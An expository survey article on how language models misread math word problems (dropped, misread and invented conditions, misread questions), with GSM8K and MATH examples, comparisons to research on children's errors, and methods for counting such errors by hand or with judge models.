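# When language models misread a problem: how dropped, misread and invented conditions are told apart from bad reasoning, and how often they occur

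## What it means to misread a problem

A language model misreads a problem when it solves a different problem from the one in the prompt. It may leave out a fact, confuse how two quantities relate, add a fact of its own, or work out something other than what was asked. Even if the logic and arithmetic are correct from then on, the answer will still be wrong. "Misreading" here means only that the solution doesn't match the problem, whatever happened inside the model.

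Distinguishing misreading from bad reasoning matters because the two need different fixes. More practice at calculating will not help a model that already calculates correctly from the wrong facts. And if a low score on a reasoning test comes partly from misreading, the score is a poor measure of how well the model reasons.

### Word problems, chains of thought and final answers

Most research on the subject uses word problems, which are mathematical problems written in ordinary prose. The solver must work out what to calculate. In one easy example, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 of them, and packs the rest two to a bag. How many bags can she fill? The problem comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that Karl Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. Its test set has 1,319 questions.

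Models usually answer such questions with a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. For the lollipops, a model might write that 28 are left and that 28 / 2 = 14. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models write this way, and that doing so raised the score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. They also prompted an older Google model, LaMDA, to write only an equation before its answer. It then solved 5.4 percent of GSM8K, compared with 6.5 percent with no working and 14.3 percent with steps in prose. Their explanation was that the language of the questions is too hard for the model to turn directly into an equation.

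Researchers normally score GSM8K by the final number alone, which is quick and leaves little to judgement but discards the information needed to tell what went wrong. In one problem, Dan plants 3 rose bushes, each with 25 roses, and each rose has 8 thorns. LaMDA answered 300 thorns instead of 600. In another, printed in *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT answered that a truck could carry 77 boxes instead of 83. Both answers are marked wrong. The written steps show that LaMDA set up the right product, 3 × 25 × 8, but multiplied it incorrectly, whereas ChatGPT divided correctly but used a weight that appears nowhere in the problem.

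A flawed solution can also produce a correct answer. In another GSM8K problem, 36 penguins are sunbathing. A third of them go swimming, and another third go into a cave to eat. The problem asks how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then answered 12. That number is correct, but the solution never subtracts anything from 36.

### The stated problem and the solved problem

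To say exactly what a misreading is, it helps to have some notation.

- C denotes the set of conditions in the problem. A condition is a fact, relation or limit that the problem states and the answer must respect.
- q denotes the question.
- C′ and q′ denote the conditions and the question that the written solution implies.

In the lollipop problem, C contains three conditions (30 lollipops at the start, 2 eaten, 2 per bag) and q is the number of bags. A reader can find C′ by checking what each step of the solution assumes, and q′ by checking what quantity the last calculation gives.

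The comparison concerns content, not wording. A solution may rely on things that the problem implies or that any reader knows. If Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, counting the pieces requires knowing that a foot has 12 inches. The problem does not state this fact, but using it is not an error. Some problems also contain numbers that the answer does not depend on, and a good solution ignores them.

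A misreading, then, is a case in which the pair (C′, q′) differs from (C, q) in a way that can change the answer. The possible differences give the types. A set of conditions can lose a member, gain one, or have one member replaced by another. A question can only be replaced, because every solution answers something. So there are four:

- **Dropped condition**: the answer depends on a condition in C, and the solution never uses it.
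- **Misread relation**: C′ contains a different relation between quantities in place of the stated one.
- **Invented condition**: C′ contains a condition that the problem neither states nor implies.
- **Misread question**: C′ agrees with C, but q′ is not q.

A solution that starts from the wrong facts can contain reasoning errors too. It counts as a pure misreading only if its final answer is also correct for (C′, q′).

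A LaMDA solution that Wei and colleagues quote fails this second test. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25 percent more points in the second 20 minutes. Asked for an equation only, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation adds 25 percent of the 20 minutes instead of 25 percent of the 4 points, so the solution misreads a relation. But 4 + 20 × 0.25 is 9, so the answer is wrong even for the misread problem, and the error is not purely a misreading. The correct answer to the original problem is also 9 (4 points and then 5), so LaMDA would have been marked correct despite the misreading if its arithmetic had been right.

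C′ has to come from the solution's steps. If one could make it up afterwards to fit the answer, the second test would be worthless, because every wrong number is the right answer to some problem. For example, 300 thorns would be correct if each rose had 4 thorns. LaMDA's solution restates all three facts about Dan's roses correctly, so C′ equals C and the error is in the arithmetic.

The pair (C′, q′) describes the written solution, but it may not describe anything in the model's internal processing. Wei and colleagues call a chain of thought a window on how the model may have reached its answer, and add that fully explaining the underlying computation remains an open question.

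### An example of each type

Three of the four examples below are ChatGPT solutions from Xue and colleagues, who were building a method that reconstructs a problem from its solution. The fourth, about a coin, is from LaMDA. Both models are old, so the examples illustrate the types of misreading, not how often current models make them.

In one example of a dropped condition, a problem says that today's meeting has moved to 11 am "tomorrow, 10/16/1924", and asks for the date one year ago from today. If tomorrow is October 16, today is October 15, and the answer is 10/15/1923. ChatGPT took October 16 as the current date and answered 10/16/1923. It subtracted the year correctly, so its only error was misreading the problem.

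The solution drops the word "tomorrow" and takes October 16 as today's date, so it also replaces one relation (the date is today plus one) with another (the date is today). Xue and colleagues still classify the error as an overlooked condition, which seems reasonable because the loss of one word accounts for all of it. Their gardening problem is a case with no replacement. Mary receives 18 new potted plants, already has 2 on each of 40 window ledges, and will give away 1 from each ledge, so she keeps 18 + 80 − 40 = 58. ChatGPT's solution computes 80 − 40 = 40 and leaves out the 18 new plants.

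**Misread relation.** Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver ones. How many are gold? Writing g for gold and s for silver, the conditions are

g + s = 110 and g = s + 30.

Substituting g = s + 30 into g + s = 110 gives 2s + 30 = 110, so s = 40 and g = 70. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110 to get 80 silver coins, then subtracted 80 from 110 to get 30 gold coins, and answered 30. The simplest explanation is that it used g = 30 in place of g = s + 30. Under that condition, its steps and its answer are correct, since 30 gold and 80 silver coins make 110.

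Wei and colleagues instead attribute the error to the model not understanding that 110 is the total. On that view, the model treats 110 as the number of gold coins in the first subtraction, which would leave 80 silver. But the second subtraction only makes sense if 110 is the total. The solution would then contradict itself, so no single C′ would fit it and it would fail the test for a pure misreading. The first account seems preferable because it needs one mistake rather than two, but the written steps do not show which account is correct.

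**Invented condition.** A bridge can bear 5,000 pounds. A truck and its driver weigh 3,755 pounds together, and the truck carries identical boxes of 15 pounds each. What is the largest number of boxes it can take across? The correct answer is 83, because the bridge can bear another 1,245 pounds and 1,245 / 15 = 83. ChatGPT's solution uses 16 pounds per box, 15 for the contents and 1 for the box itself. The extra pound isn't in the problem and contradicts the weight given there. The rest of the solution follows correctly from the wrong weight, since 1,245 / 16 is a little under 78, which gives 77 boxes.

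This is the easiest of the four types to diagnose because ChatGPT stated its assumption explicitly. The other types leave less evidence in the solution. Nothing in the solution to the gardening problem shows that 18 plants are missing, so a reader can find the omission only by checking the solution against each condition in the problem.

ChatGPT misread the question in a problem about explorers in a cave. The cave is 1,218 feet deep, and the explorers have reached 849 feet, travelling at a speed of 17 (the problem gives no unit). The question is how much farther it is to the end. The answer is 369 feet, and the speed is not needed. ChatGPT found this distance but then divided it by 17 and gave a final answer of 22 units of time, which is, after rounding, how long the rest of the descent will take.

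This is still a misreading, even though the correct distance appears in the solution, because the final answer is a time and the problem asks for a distance. Xue and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a mailman must deliver 4 pieces of junk mail to each house in each of 81 blocks, with 12 houses to a block. The question is how many pieces go to each block, which is 4 × 12 = 48. ChatGPT also multiplied by the 81 blocks and gave 3,888, the total for the neighbourhood, but its closing sentence still calls this the number for each block. So q′ has to come from the calculation, since the sentence around the final number may simply repeat the words of the original question.

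### Where the labels run into each other

Kelian has two recipes, one with 20 instructions and one with twice as many. How many instructions must Kelian read to prepare both dishes? The answer is 60, but LaMDA worked out that the second recipe has 40 instructions and answered 40.

Wei and colleagues call this a missing step because they sorted wrong solutions by the smallest change that would correct them, and this one only needs 20 and 40 added together. But 40 is also the correct answer to a different question, how many instructions the second recipe has, so on the definitions above the solution could count as a pure misreading of the question. LaMDA's last sentence says that Kelian has to read 40 instructions for the two dishes, which looks like evidence that the model read the question correctly, but the junk mail example shows that such a sentence is weak evidence.

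The two cases differ in that ChatGPT did too much work and LaMDA did too little. On the junk mail problem, ChatGPT multiplied by 81, which is useful only for answering the other question. On the recipe problem, LaMDA stopped early, which is also what would happen if it had forgotten a step. The evidence for a misread question is therefore weaker on the recipe problem, though a misreading is still possible.

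The label "missing step" can also cover failures that are plainly misreadings. In one problem, Stephen's groceries come to $40, the delivery firm adds a 25 percent fee and $3 for delivery, and he adds a $4 tip, for a total of $57. A smaller version of PaLM included the fee and the delivery charge but left out the tip and answered $53, which is correct for the bill without a tip. Wei and colleagues list this as a missing step as well, while here it counts as a dropped condition. Both descriptions are correct, since theirs is based on how to repair the solution and ours on how it departs from the problem. People who count errors under the two schemes will get different totals from the same solutions.

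Several types can also occur in the same solution. In one problem, Tom sails out from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and comes back at 6 miles per hour, and the question is how long the return takes. He has 30 miles to cover, so it takes 5 hours. The smaller PaLM multiplied 3 hours by 6 miles per hour and answered 18 miles. This solution never uses the outward speed, treats the return as also lasting 3 hours, and gives a distance instead of a time.

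The definitions assume that C and q are fixed, but some problems are ambiguous, and a solver who picks one of two fair readings has not misread anything. Ma (2025), in *Understanding Mathematical Misunderstandings*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, reviewed GSM8K questions that a model had answered wrongly and set some aside as ambiguous. One question is how long it will take before someone has 60 snowballs, with no unit named. Five hours and 300 minutes are the same length of time, but the answer key accepts only one number, which is a fault in the test.

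Another question Ma sets aside is more debatable. Mel runs a 900-watt air conditioner for 8 hours a day and "reduces the time" by 5 hours. How much energy does that save in 30 days? Read literally, the answer is 5 × 0.9 × 30 = 135 kilowatt-hours. If Mel reduces the time *to* 5 hours, the saving is 3 hours a day, or 81 kilowatt-hours. Ma holds that both readings are grammatical. That seems too generous, because "by 5 hours" and "to 5 hours" mean different things, and a solver who swaps them has misread a relation. But careful people can evidently disagree about such cases, and how they settle them will slightly affect how many misreadings they find in a benchmark.

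### The same question about children

Researchers in mathematics education faced the problem long before language models existed. In 1977 the Australian educator M. Anne Newman published a procedure for finding where a pupil's solution first breaks down. *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of "What Is Basic in School Mathematics?"* (Ellerton and Clements, 1992) describes five stages a pupil has to get through: read the problem, comprehend it, transform it into a method, carry out the method, and encode the answer in acceptable written form. An interviewer goes back over the question with the pupil, who reads it aloud, says what it asks, names a method, shows the working and writes down the answer. The interviewer then classifies the error by the first stage at which the pupil fails. Newman tried this with 124 low-achieving sixth-graders. Reading accounted for 13 percent of their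 errors, comprehension for 22 percent and transformation for 12 percent, so nearly half of the errors arose before the pupils had calculated anything.

The clearest precedent for the idea of a pure misreading comes from work on younger children. Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988), in *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, asked children to recall problems before or after solving them, and to supply the final question for problems that lacked one. Children who solved a problem correctly tended to recall its structure accurately. The wrong answers were correct solutions to the problems as the children had misunderstood them. The researchers then reproduced the pattern of errors in a computer simulation by changing how the program interpreted language, but not its knowledge of how sets and their parts relate.

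*The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004) describes a problem that Cummins and her colleagues gave to first-graders: Mary has 6 marbles, John has 2, how many fewer does John have than Mary? Only 27 percent got it right, though all of them could do 6 − 2. The expressions that caused trouble included "some", "altogether" and "more than". LaMDA also went wrong on "more than" in the coin problem. In Koedinger and Nathan's own experiments, however, students who were just starting algebra did better on simple story problems than on the matching equations, because they had trouble understanding the symbols.

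Ellerton and Clements (1996), in *Newman Error Analysis*, tested a problem that closely matches the coin problem. They asked seventh-graders in Malaysia and Australia how many boys were in a room of 20 children if there were 4 more girls than boys. The answer is 8, but 90 percent of the 145 Malaysian pupils and 59 percent of the 61 Australian pupils got it wrong. Interviewers attributed only 21 percent of the Malaysian errors and 6 percent of the Australian ones to comprehension. They attributed 78 and 86 percent to transformation, the category for pupils who understand the question but cannot find a method for answering it. A wrong answer to a problem of this form is therefore not enough to establish that the solver misread the relation.

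## Collecting wrong answers and sorting them by hand

The most direct way to learn how often a model misreads problems is to read the solutions behind its wrong answers and sort them by what went wrong. Researchers draw a sample of wrong answers, remove those where the question or the answer key is at fault, and fix a set of categories. They then decide whether to label only the first error in a solution or all of them. Ideally, several people label the same solutions and report how often they agreed. These choices greatly affect the results, and the share of wrong answers attributed to errors of understanding ranges from 32 to 78 percent in the hand counts below.

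### Drawing the sample

A researcher can sample either questions or wrong answers. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) drew 100 questions at random from GSM8K, gave them to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and read the 46 solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues instead drew 50 at random from the wrong answers LaMDA gave on the same benchmark.

Sampling from all questions shows how common an error is both among all questions and among wrong answers, but it yields few wrong answers to sort when the model is good. A model that is right 97 percent of the time will get only about three of 100 questions wrong. Sampling only from wrong answers avoids this problem, but the researcher then also needs the model's accuracy to estimate how common an error is among all questions.

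Reading solutions is slow, so samples tend to be small. Wei and colleagues put 27 of their 50 solutions, or 54 percent, in the group with the most serious errors. With so few solutions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 67 percent, even if every label is right.

A sample of wrong answers also leaves out misreadings that happen to end in the correct number. These seem to be rare on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct answers too, and their appendix lists only one that came from wrong reasoning, though the main text counts two. They add that models are much more likely to reach a correct answer by luck on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so a count based on wrong answers alone would miss more misreadings there.

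### Removing faulty questions and keys

A correct solution can be marked wrong because the question is ambiguous, the answer key is mistaken, or the scoring program fails to recognise a correct answer in another form. The snowball question, which names no unit, involves both ambiguity and a scoring failure.

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, made the largest and most recent of these counts and screened their data most thoroughly. They studied answers to MATH, a benchmark whose 5,000 test problems run from secondary school to early undergraduate level. Their scoring program compared answers character by character, so it treated 1 − √2 and −√2 + 1 as different. They therefore had a second model compare each rejected answer with the key, checked by hand the pairs it judged equal, and removed those problems. That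 left 583 wrong answers. When they read these, they found 15 more that were not the model's fault, because the key was wrong or the answer differed from it only in something like a missing unit.

Fifteen out of 583 is under 3 percent, which would not change any conclusion. But as models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, while the number of faulty questions in a benchmark stays the same. If, for illustration, 1 percent of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions had a wrong answer key, that would be 13 questions. LaMDA got about 1,130 wrong, so those 13 would make little difference. GPT-4 scored 97.1 percent with a prompt from *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which leaves 38 wrong answers. Faulty keys could account for a third of them.

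Later models leave even fewer wrong answers to sort. For *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model solve 1,000 GSM8K questions and kept the 983 solutions whose final answers matched the key. So o3 failed on at most 17 questions, and a few faulty questions among those would substantially change any breakdown of its errors.

Faulty questions are likely to inflate the count of misreadings in particular. If a question has two fair readings and the key follows one of them, a model that follows the other will seem to have correctly solved a different problem, and a labeller who trusts the key will record a pure misreading. A wrong key has a similar effect. When the key marks a correct answer as wrong and the labeller finds no mistake in the calculation, the labeller may well conclude that the model must have misunderstood something.

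Researchers usually check only the answers marked wrong. This is enough to find what share of the real errors are misreadings, but it doesn't fully correct the accuracy score, because an error in the answer key can also make a wrong answer count as right.

### Fixing the categories

Wei and colleagues sorted LaMDA's 50 wrong solutions by the smallest change that would correct each one. A calculator would have fixed 8 percent. Another 16 percent needed different numbers in the equations but no change to the words, and 22 percent were missing a single step. The remaining 54 percent needed substantial edits, and almost all of these involved some error in understanding the problem.

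The 54 percent includes every wrong solution that a small repair would not fix, whether or not the model misread the problem. One of these solutions was to a problem in which 20 percent of a dance class take contemporary dance, 25 percent of the rest take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. The correct percentage for hip-hop is 60. LaMDA defined the hip-hop percentage in terms of itself, wrote (25 + 20) − (25 + 20) = 100%, and answered 100. A pure misreading would be a sound solution to a different problem, but it is hard to name any problem that this solves. Eight of the 27 solutions in the group were incoherent in this way, so the share of pure misreadings must be well below 54 percent.

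Some misreadings also fall outside the group, like the bill that left out Stephen's tip. Another problem asks how many people attend when four schools each send a girls' and a boys' basketball team, with five players and a coach for each team. The 8 teams have 40 players and 8 coaches, so the answer is 48. The smaller PaLM model added only 4 coaches and answered 44, which would be correct if each school sent one coach. Wei and colleagues list both errors as missing steps, but the basketball error could equally be a misread relation, with "for each team" replaced by "for each school", although the model's solution does repeat that each team has a coach.

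The group for wrong numbers in equations raises the same problem. In one question, Jill works 50 weeks a year, including 15 hours a week as a cheerleading coach at $30 an hour. LaMDA restated all of this correctly, but then calculated her yearly coaching hours as 15 × 30, using her hourly pay instead of the number of weeks. A labeller could call this a misreading or a slip in writing the equation, depending on how much weight they give the correct restatement.

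Wang and colleagues sorted errors into calculation errors, missing steps, and "semantic misunderstanding". They describe the last as covering other errors in understanding the problem and in the coherence of the reasoning, so this category too includes whatever doesn't fit the narrower ones.

Xue and colleagues, by contrast, sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers into overlooked conditions, hallucinated conditions, misinterpreted questions and everything else, which covers errors of calculation and logic. They have no separate class for a misread relation. They count a condition as hallucinated when the solution substitutes it for a stated one, so the coin problem, where "30 more than" became "30", would probably fall into that class.

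Counts of invented conditions are the hardest to compare because papers classify them differently. Xue and colleagues group them with other failures to follow the problem as stated. Zhong and colleagues count hallucinations and missing steps as "process errors", separate from errors of understanding. Wei and colleagues put them under "other" when sorting PaLM's errors.

Any catch-all category tends to grow, because labellers put doubtful cases in it. A better scheme would state what a solution must contain to enter each category, including the reasoning-error categories, and would keep a separate category for solutions that nobody can classify.

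It also helps to define the categories using one set of solutions and count errors in another. Yoshida and colleagues took their broad groups from earlier studies, then compared the errors within each group and sorted similar ones into 21 classes. This is a sensible way to find classes, but they counted errors on the same 583 problems, so the classes may fit those problems better than they would fit new ones.

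### Labelling the first error or every error

A solution can contain several errors. One option is to label only the first, as Newman's interviewers did with schoolchildren, so that the shares of the error types add up to 100 percent. This also avoids counting the consequences of an error as further errors, because everything a model calculates after dropping a condition may be wrong.

The disadvantage is that early errors hide later ones. Wei and colleagues' count gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Of 50 wrong LaMDA solutions, 8 percent had a calculation error as their only fault, and another 34 percent had one alongside some other error. Calculation errors therefore account for 8 or 42 percent of the solutions, depending on whether those with other errors are included.

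The first-error rule favours misreading because a solver normally reads before calculating. Suppose a model misreads 30 percent of questions and, independently, makes a calculation error on 30 percent, and that either mistake makes the answer wrong. It will answer 51 percent of questions wrongly:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51.

A first-error count would attribute 30 of every 51 wrong answers to misreading and 21 to calculation, or 59 and 41 percent, although the two mistakes are equally common. It would also overstate how much better reading could help. A model that never misread would still make its calculation errors, so its proportion of wrong answers would fall from 51 to 30 percent, a drop of 21 points rather than the 30 suggested by the count.

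Labelling every error avoids this bias, but the shares then add up to more than 100 percent, and the labeller has to judge which later errors are independent of the first. Counting only first errors is better for finding where solutions start to go wrong, while counting every error is better for finding everything a model would have to improve.

### Having several people label

Whether a solution misreads a problem is often a matter of judgement. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a 4-foot wire. The smaller PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 instead of 8. Wei and colleagues call this an error of understanding, and 24 would be correct if she had cut each foot into six pieces. Another reader might say that the model skipped a step by not converting feet into inches, or that it multiplied when it should have divided.

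The usual safeguard is to have two or more people label the same solutions independently. Simple agreement is a poor measure of how well this works, because people who use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the proportion of solutions on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the proportion on which chance alone would make them agree, then

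κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two people each label 60 of the same 100 solutions as misreadings, and their labels agree on 80 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52% of them, so κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Wei, Wang, Xue and Yoshida and their colleagues all describe their hand labelling but do not give such a figure, so readers cannot tell how much the counts would change with different labellers. The change could be considerable for borderline cases like the wire.

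### Shares of errors and rates over questions

Two different numbers can answer the question of how common misreading is. The share is the proportion of wrong answers that involve a misreading. The rate is the proportion of all questions that the model gets wrong in this way. If a is the model's accuracy and s is the share, then the rate is

r = (1 − a) × s.

LaMDA answered 14.3 percent of GSM8K questions correctly and 85.7 percent wrongly. If we count the 54 percent of wrong answers that needed substantial edits as errors of understanding, these errors occurred on about 46 percent of all questions (0.857 × 0.54).

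Wang and colleagues report calculation errors at 7 percent, missing steps at 12 percent and misunderstandings at 27 percent. These are percentages of all 100 questions, so they add up to 46, the number of wrong answers. They are easy to mistake for shares of the wrong answers because the figure that reports them is described as an analysis of those 46. Misunderstandings caused 27 of the 46 errors, or 59 percent.

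The same paper shows that misunderstandings can make up a larger share of wrong answers without becoming more frequent. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-3 made fewer calculation errors and left out fewer steps, and its wrong answers fell from 46 to 39. Misunderstandings stayed at 27, so their share rose from 59 to 69 percent.

The table lists the hand counts in order of publication. Those from before 2025 are of historical interest, since the models are several generations old. "Understanding errors" covers whatever the researchers placed under that heading. For Xue and colleagues, it combines their three classes of inconsistency with the problem.

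| Count | Model | Benchmark | Wrong answers read | Understanding errors | Share | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | LaMDA | GSM8K | 50 | 27 | 54% | 46% |
| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | PaLM, smaller version | GSM8K | 45 | 20 | 44% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3 | GSM8K | 46 | 27 | 59% | 27% |
| Xue and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT | not named | 100 | 45 | 45% | unknown |
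| Zhong and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 82 | 64 | 78% | 21% |
| Yoshida and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 583 | 185 | 32% | 4% or more |

In the four GSM8K counts, the rate falls from 46 to 21 percent as the models improve, while the share shows no such decline and is highest for the best model. The rate falls partly because it can't exceed the proportion of questions the model gets wrong. The pattern also fits the idea that these models improved at least as fast at calculating and completing their steps as at understanding the question. The evidence for this is weak, since different people labelled the solutions under different rules.

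Zhong and colleagues sampled 300 questions, of which GPT-3.5 Turbo got 82 wrong. By hand, they attributed 64 of those errors to understanding, 6 to calculation and 12 to process. Understanding errors therefore occurred on 21 percent of the sampled questions. The rate on the full test set is probably nearer 16 percent, because the model got only 21 percent of that set wrong, compared with 27 percent of the sample. The table uses the hand counts, while the front of the paper gives 54, 18 and 10, based on labels GPT-3.5 assigned.

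Xue and colleagues counted 100 ChatGPT errors: 6 overlooked conditions, 31 hallucinated conditions, 8 misinterpreted questions and 55 others. The first three categories, 45 errors in all, are misreadings. They tested ChatGPT on seven benchmarks but don't say which ones the 100 errors came from, so we can't calculate how often misreading led to a wrong answer. The rate would be about 9 percent of problems if all the errors came from GSM8K, where ChatGPT was right 79 percent of the time, and about 22 percent if they came from AQuA, a set of algebra questions on which it scored 51 percent.

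One of the hand counts can be checked against an experiment. LaMDA got 85.7 percent of the problems wrong, so if 8 percent of those wrong answers needed only a calculator, giving it one should have raised its score by 0.08 × 85.7, or about 7 points. When Wei and colleagues ran the model's equations through a Python program, the score rose from 14.3 to 17.8 percent, half the predicted gain. The gap could be due to chance, because the 8 percent is just four solutions out of 50, a sample too small to measure the smaller categories precisely.

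### 583 wrong answers on harder mathematics

Yoshida and colleagues' count is the most informative of these because it is larger and has finer categories. They ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, on all 5,000 MATH test problems. They labelled every wrong answer that remained after screening, and did so by hand because they considered even strong models unreliable at classifying errors.

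The largest group is errors of logic and reasoning, with 230. There are 185 errors in understanding the problem, 135 in arithmetic and algebra, and 32 in knowledge of mathematical concepts. The other 52 are the 15 non-errors and 37 solutions that reached the correct result but then gave a different final answer. The 185 errors of understanding divide as follows.

| Class | Count | Closest type of misreading |
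|---|---|---|
| Misread a figure, table or graph | 69 | varies |
| Ignored a stated condition | 53 | dropped condition |
| Introduced a condition not in the problem | 31 | invented condition |
| Misinterpreted a condition | 27 | misread relation |
| Misinterpreted a range, quantity or comparison | 5 | misread relation |

One of the ignored conditions is the minimum in a problem about a friend who owns at least 200 eggs. Packing the eggs in boxes of 12 leaves 1 over, and so does packing them in boxes of 13. What is the smallest number of eggs the friend could have? If N is the number of eggs, then N − 1 must be divisible by both 12 and 13, and so by 156. The candidates are 157, 313, 469 and so on, and the smallest that is at least 200 is 313. Llama answered 157. Its solution begins by restating the problem with both ways of packing the eggs but without the minimum of 200. The rest of the solution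 is correct for the restated problem, so this is a pure misreading.

The largest class, with 69 cases, is the least relevant to how models read prose. Llama 3.3 accepts only text, and MATH supplies its diagrams as drawing code, so the model has to work out from the code where the points and lines would go. This may help explain why it got 124 of 479 geometry problems wrong but only 41 of 1,187 algebra problems. Diagrams state conditions, so getting one wrong is a misreading in the broad sense. But without this class, only 116 errors of understanding remain, and their share of the 583 wrong answers falls from 32 percent to 20 percent.

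A solution could receive more than one label. The classes add up to 634 labels for 583 problems, so if every problem has at least one label, 51 are extra. If all 51 were second labels within the understanding group, 134 different problems would contain an error of understanding instead of 185, so the share is between 23 and 32 percent. The overlap affects the share less than the decision about figures does.

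The line the researchers drew between misreadings and reasoning errors is harder to allow for. The most common class, with 77 cases, is applying a theorem whose requirements the problem does not meet, or mishandling its conclusion. For example, a solution might use Pythagoras's theorem on a triangle that the problem never describes as right-angled. That is an error of logic, but it also relies on an invented condition. Yoshida and colleagues evidently see the connection, because in a prompt they wrote to reduce these errors, one question about unstated assumptions covers both the theorem class and the class for introduced conditions.

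They also have no class for a misread question. A solution that gives a time instead of a distance, like ChatGPT's to the cave problem, could have been counted among the 38 cases where the model chose the wrong final answer from several candidates, or among the 37 where it gave a different answer from the one it had derived. Most of these cases are probably not misreadings, but some may be.

The 185 errors of understanding amount to 3.7 percent of the 5,000 questions. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers left out every solution that ran past 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) without reaching an answer. In a later experiment, they allowed eight times as many tokens and scored by exact match alone. The same model averaged 1,111 wrong answers on 4,300 of the problems, or 26 percent. If 32 percent of those were also errors of understanding, the rate would be about 8 percent.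 This is probably too high, because exact match also rejects some correct answers.

### Why the shares differ

Most of the variation in the table probably comes from how the studies define their error categories. Xue and colleagues count 45 of their 100 errors as misreadings, including invented conditions. If they had counted invented conditions as process errors, as Zhong and colleagues do, only 14 misreadings would be left. A difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not plausibly have as large an effect, because ChatGPT ran on models of the GPT-3.5 family at the time.

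The difficulty of the problems also affects what share of errors are misreadings. GSM8K needs only basic arithmetic, so a model that understands a question has few ways left to go wrong, while there are many more on MATH. Nearly half of the 583 wrong answers came from the hardest of MATH's five levels, and the most common error, misapplying a theorem, has almost no equivalent on GSM8K. Misreadings can therefore make up a smaller share of errors on MATH even if its problems are no easier to read.

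*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) found a similar pattern on harder material, using 515 mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored less than 40 percent even with the most helpful prompting methods. Typically, the models made algebra mistakes, failed to recall the relevant concept, or failed to turn a concept into the right equations. In one example, GPT-4 had to count the electrons left over on the bromine atom in BrF₅. It subtracted 10 from 7, got −3, and rejected the compound as impossible. It had understood the question but didn't know how to apply the rule. The paper does not list misreading as a typical failure, but it had excluded every problem with a diagram, about 40 percent of the total. That also excluded the kind of error that was most common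 in Yoshida and colleagues' understanding group.

The effect of the model is the hardest to isolate, because almost every count uses a different model and different rules. The closest thing to a fair comparison is between Wei and colleagues' two counts on GSM8K, where errors of understanding made up 54 percent of the wrong answers for LaMDA and 44 percent for the smaller PaLM. With samples of 50 and 45, that difference could easily be chance. When they gave the 45 questions the smaller PaLM got wrong to a version with almost nine times as many parameters, it corrected a substantial portion of the errors in every category, including understanding.

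## Using a language model to label the errors

Hand labelling limits a study to a few hundred solutions. To label more, researchers use a judge model, a language model that labels or grades the output of another. This lets them compare many models on many benchmarks. But a judge can make the same labelling mistake repeatedly, and a larger sample does not correct this.

A researcher usually gives the judge the problem, the wrong solution and either the correct final number or a full reference solution. In the coin problem, the number 70 shows that LaMDA's answer of 30 is wrong, but not why. A reference solution with the line g = s + 30 lets the judge compare LaMDA's steps with correct ones. The judge then either picks a label from a fixed list or describes the error in its own words, in which case a program later groups the descriptions into categories.

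### Choosing from a fixed list

In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models on errors whose type was already known. They defined nine types and had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that each contained one error of a chosen type. This gave them 1,800 wrong solutions, half to GSM8K problems and half to problems from MathQA, a harder multiple-choice set. They then asked several models whether each solution contained an error and, if so, which type it was.

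GPT-4 detected an error about 95 percent of the time, but named the right type for only 52 percent of the GSM8K solutions and 48 percent of the MathQA ones. GPT-3.5 named the right type for 21 percent of the GSM8K solutions, which rose to 28 percent when the same nine types were listed in reverse order.

The table shows how GPT-3.5 labelled four of the types on GSM8K, pooled over several prompts. Each percentage is a share of the solutions that received any of the nine labels.

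| Planted error | Closest type of misreading | Labelled correctly | Labelled a calculation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value for something in the problem | misread relation | 20% | 30% |
| Added fact that contradicts the problem | invented condition | 70% | 6% |
| Missing step | sometimes a dropped condition | 1% | 38% |
| Wrong operator, such as + for − | sometimes a misread relation | 8% | 37% |

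An invented condition usually adds a sentence that the judge can detect. The other three errors may leave only an equation with the wrong numbers or operator, which looks much like a calculation error. A count based on this judge's labels would therefore understate the number of misreadings and overstate the share that are invented conditions. Zhong and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since GPT-3.5 attributed three times as many errors to calculation as the hand labelling did.

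These results are now mainly of historical interest. The errors were also planted, and planted errors differ from real ones. In one example, Tony runs 4 miles to a store at 10 miles per hour, and the altered solution divides 4 by 10 in one step and by 20 in the next. A model that had misread the speed would probably use 20 throughout. Li and colleagues also left comprehension errors to future work, so their nine error types only partly cover misreading.

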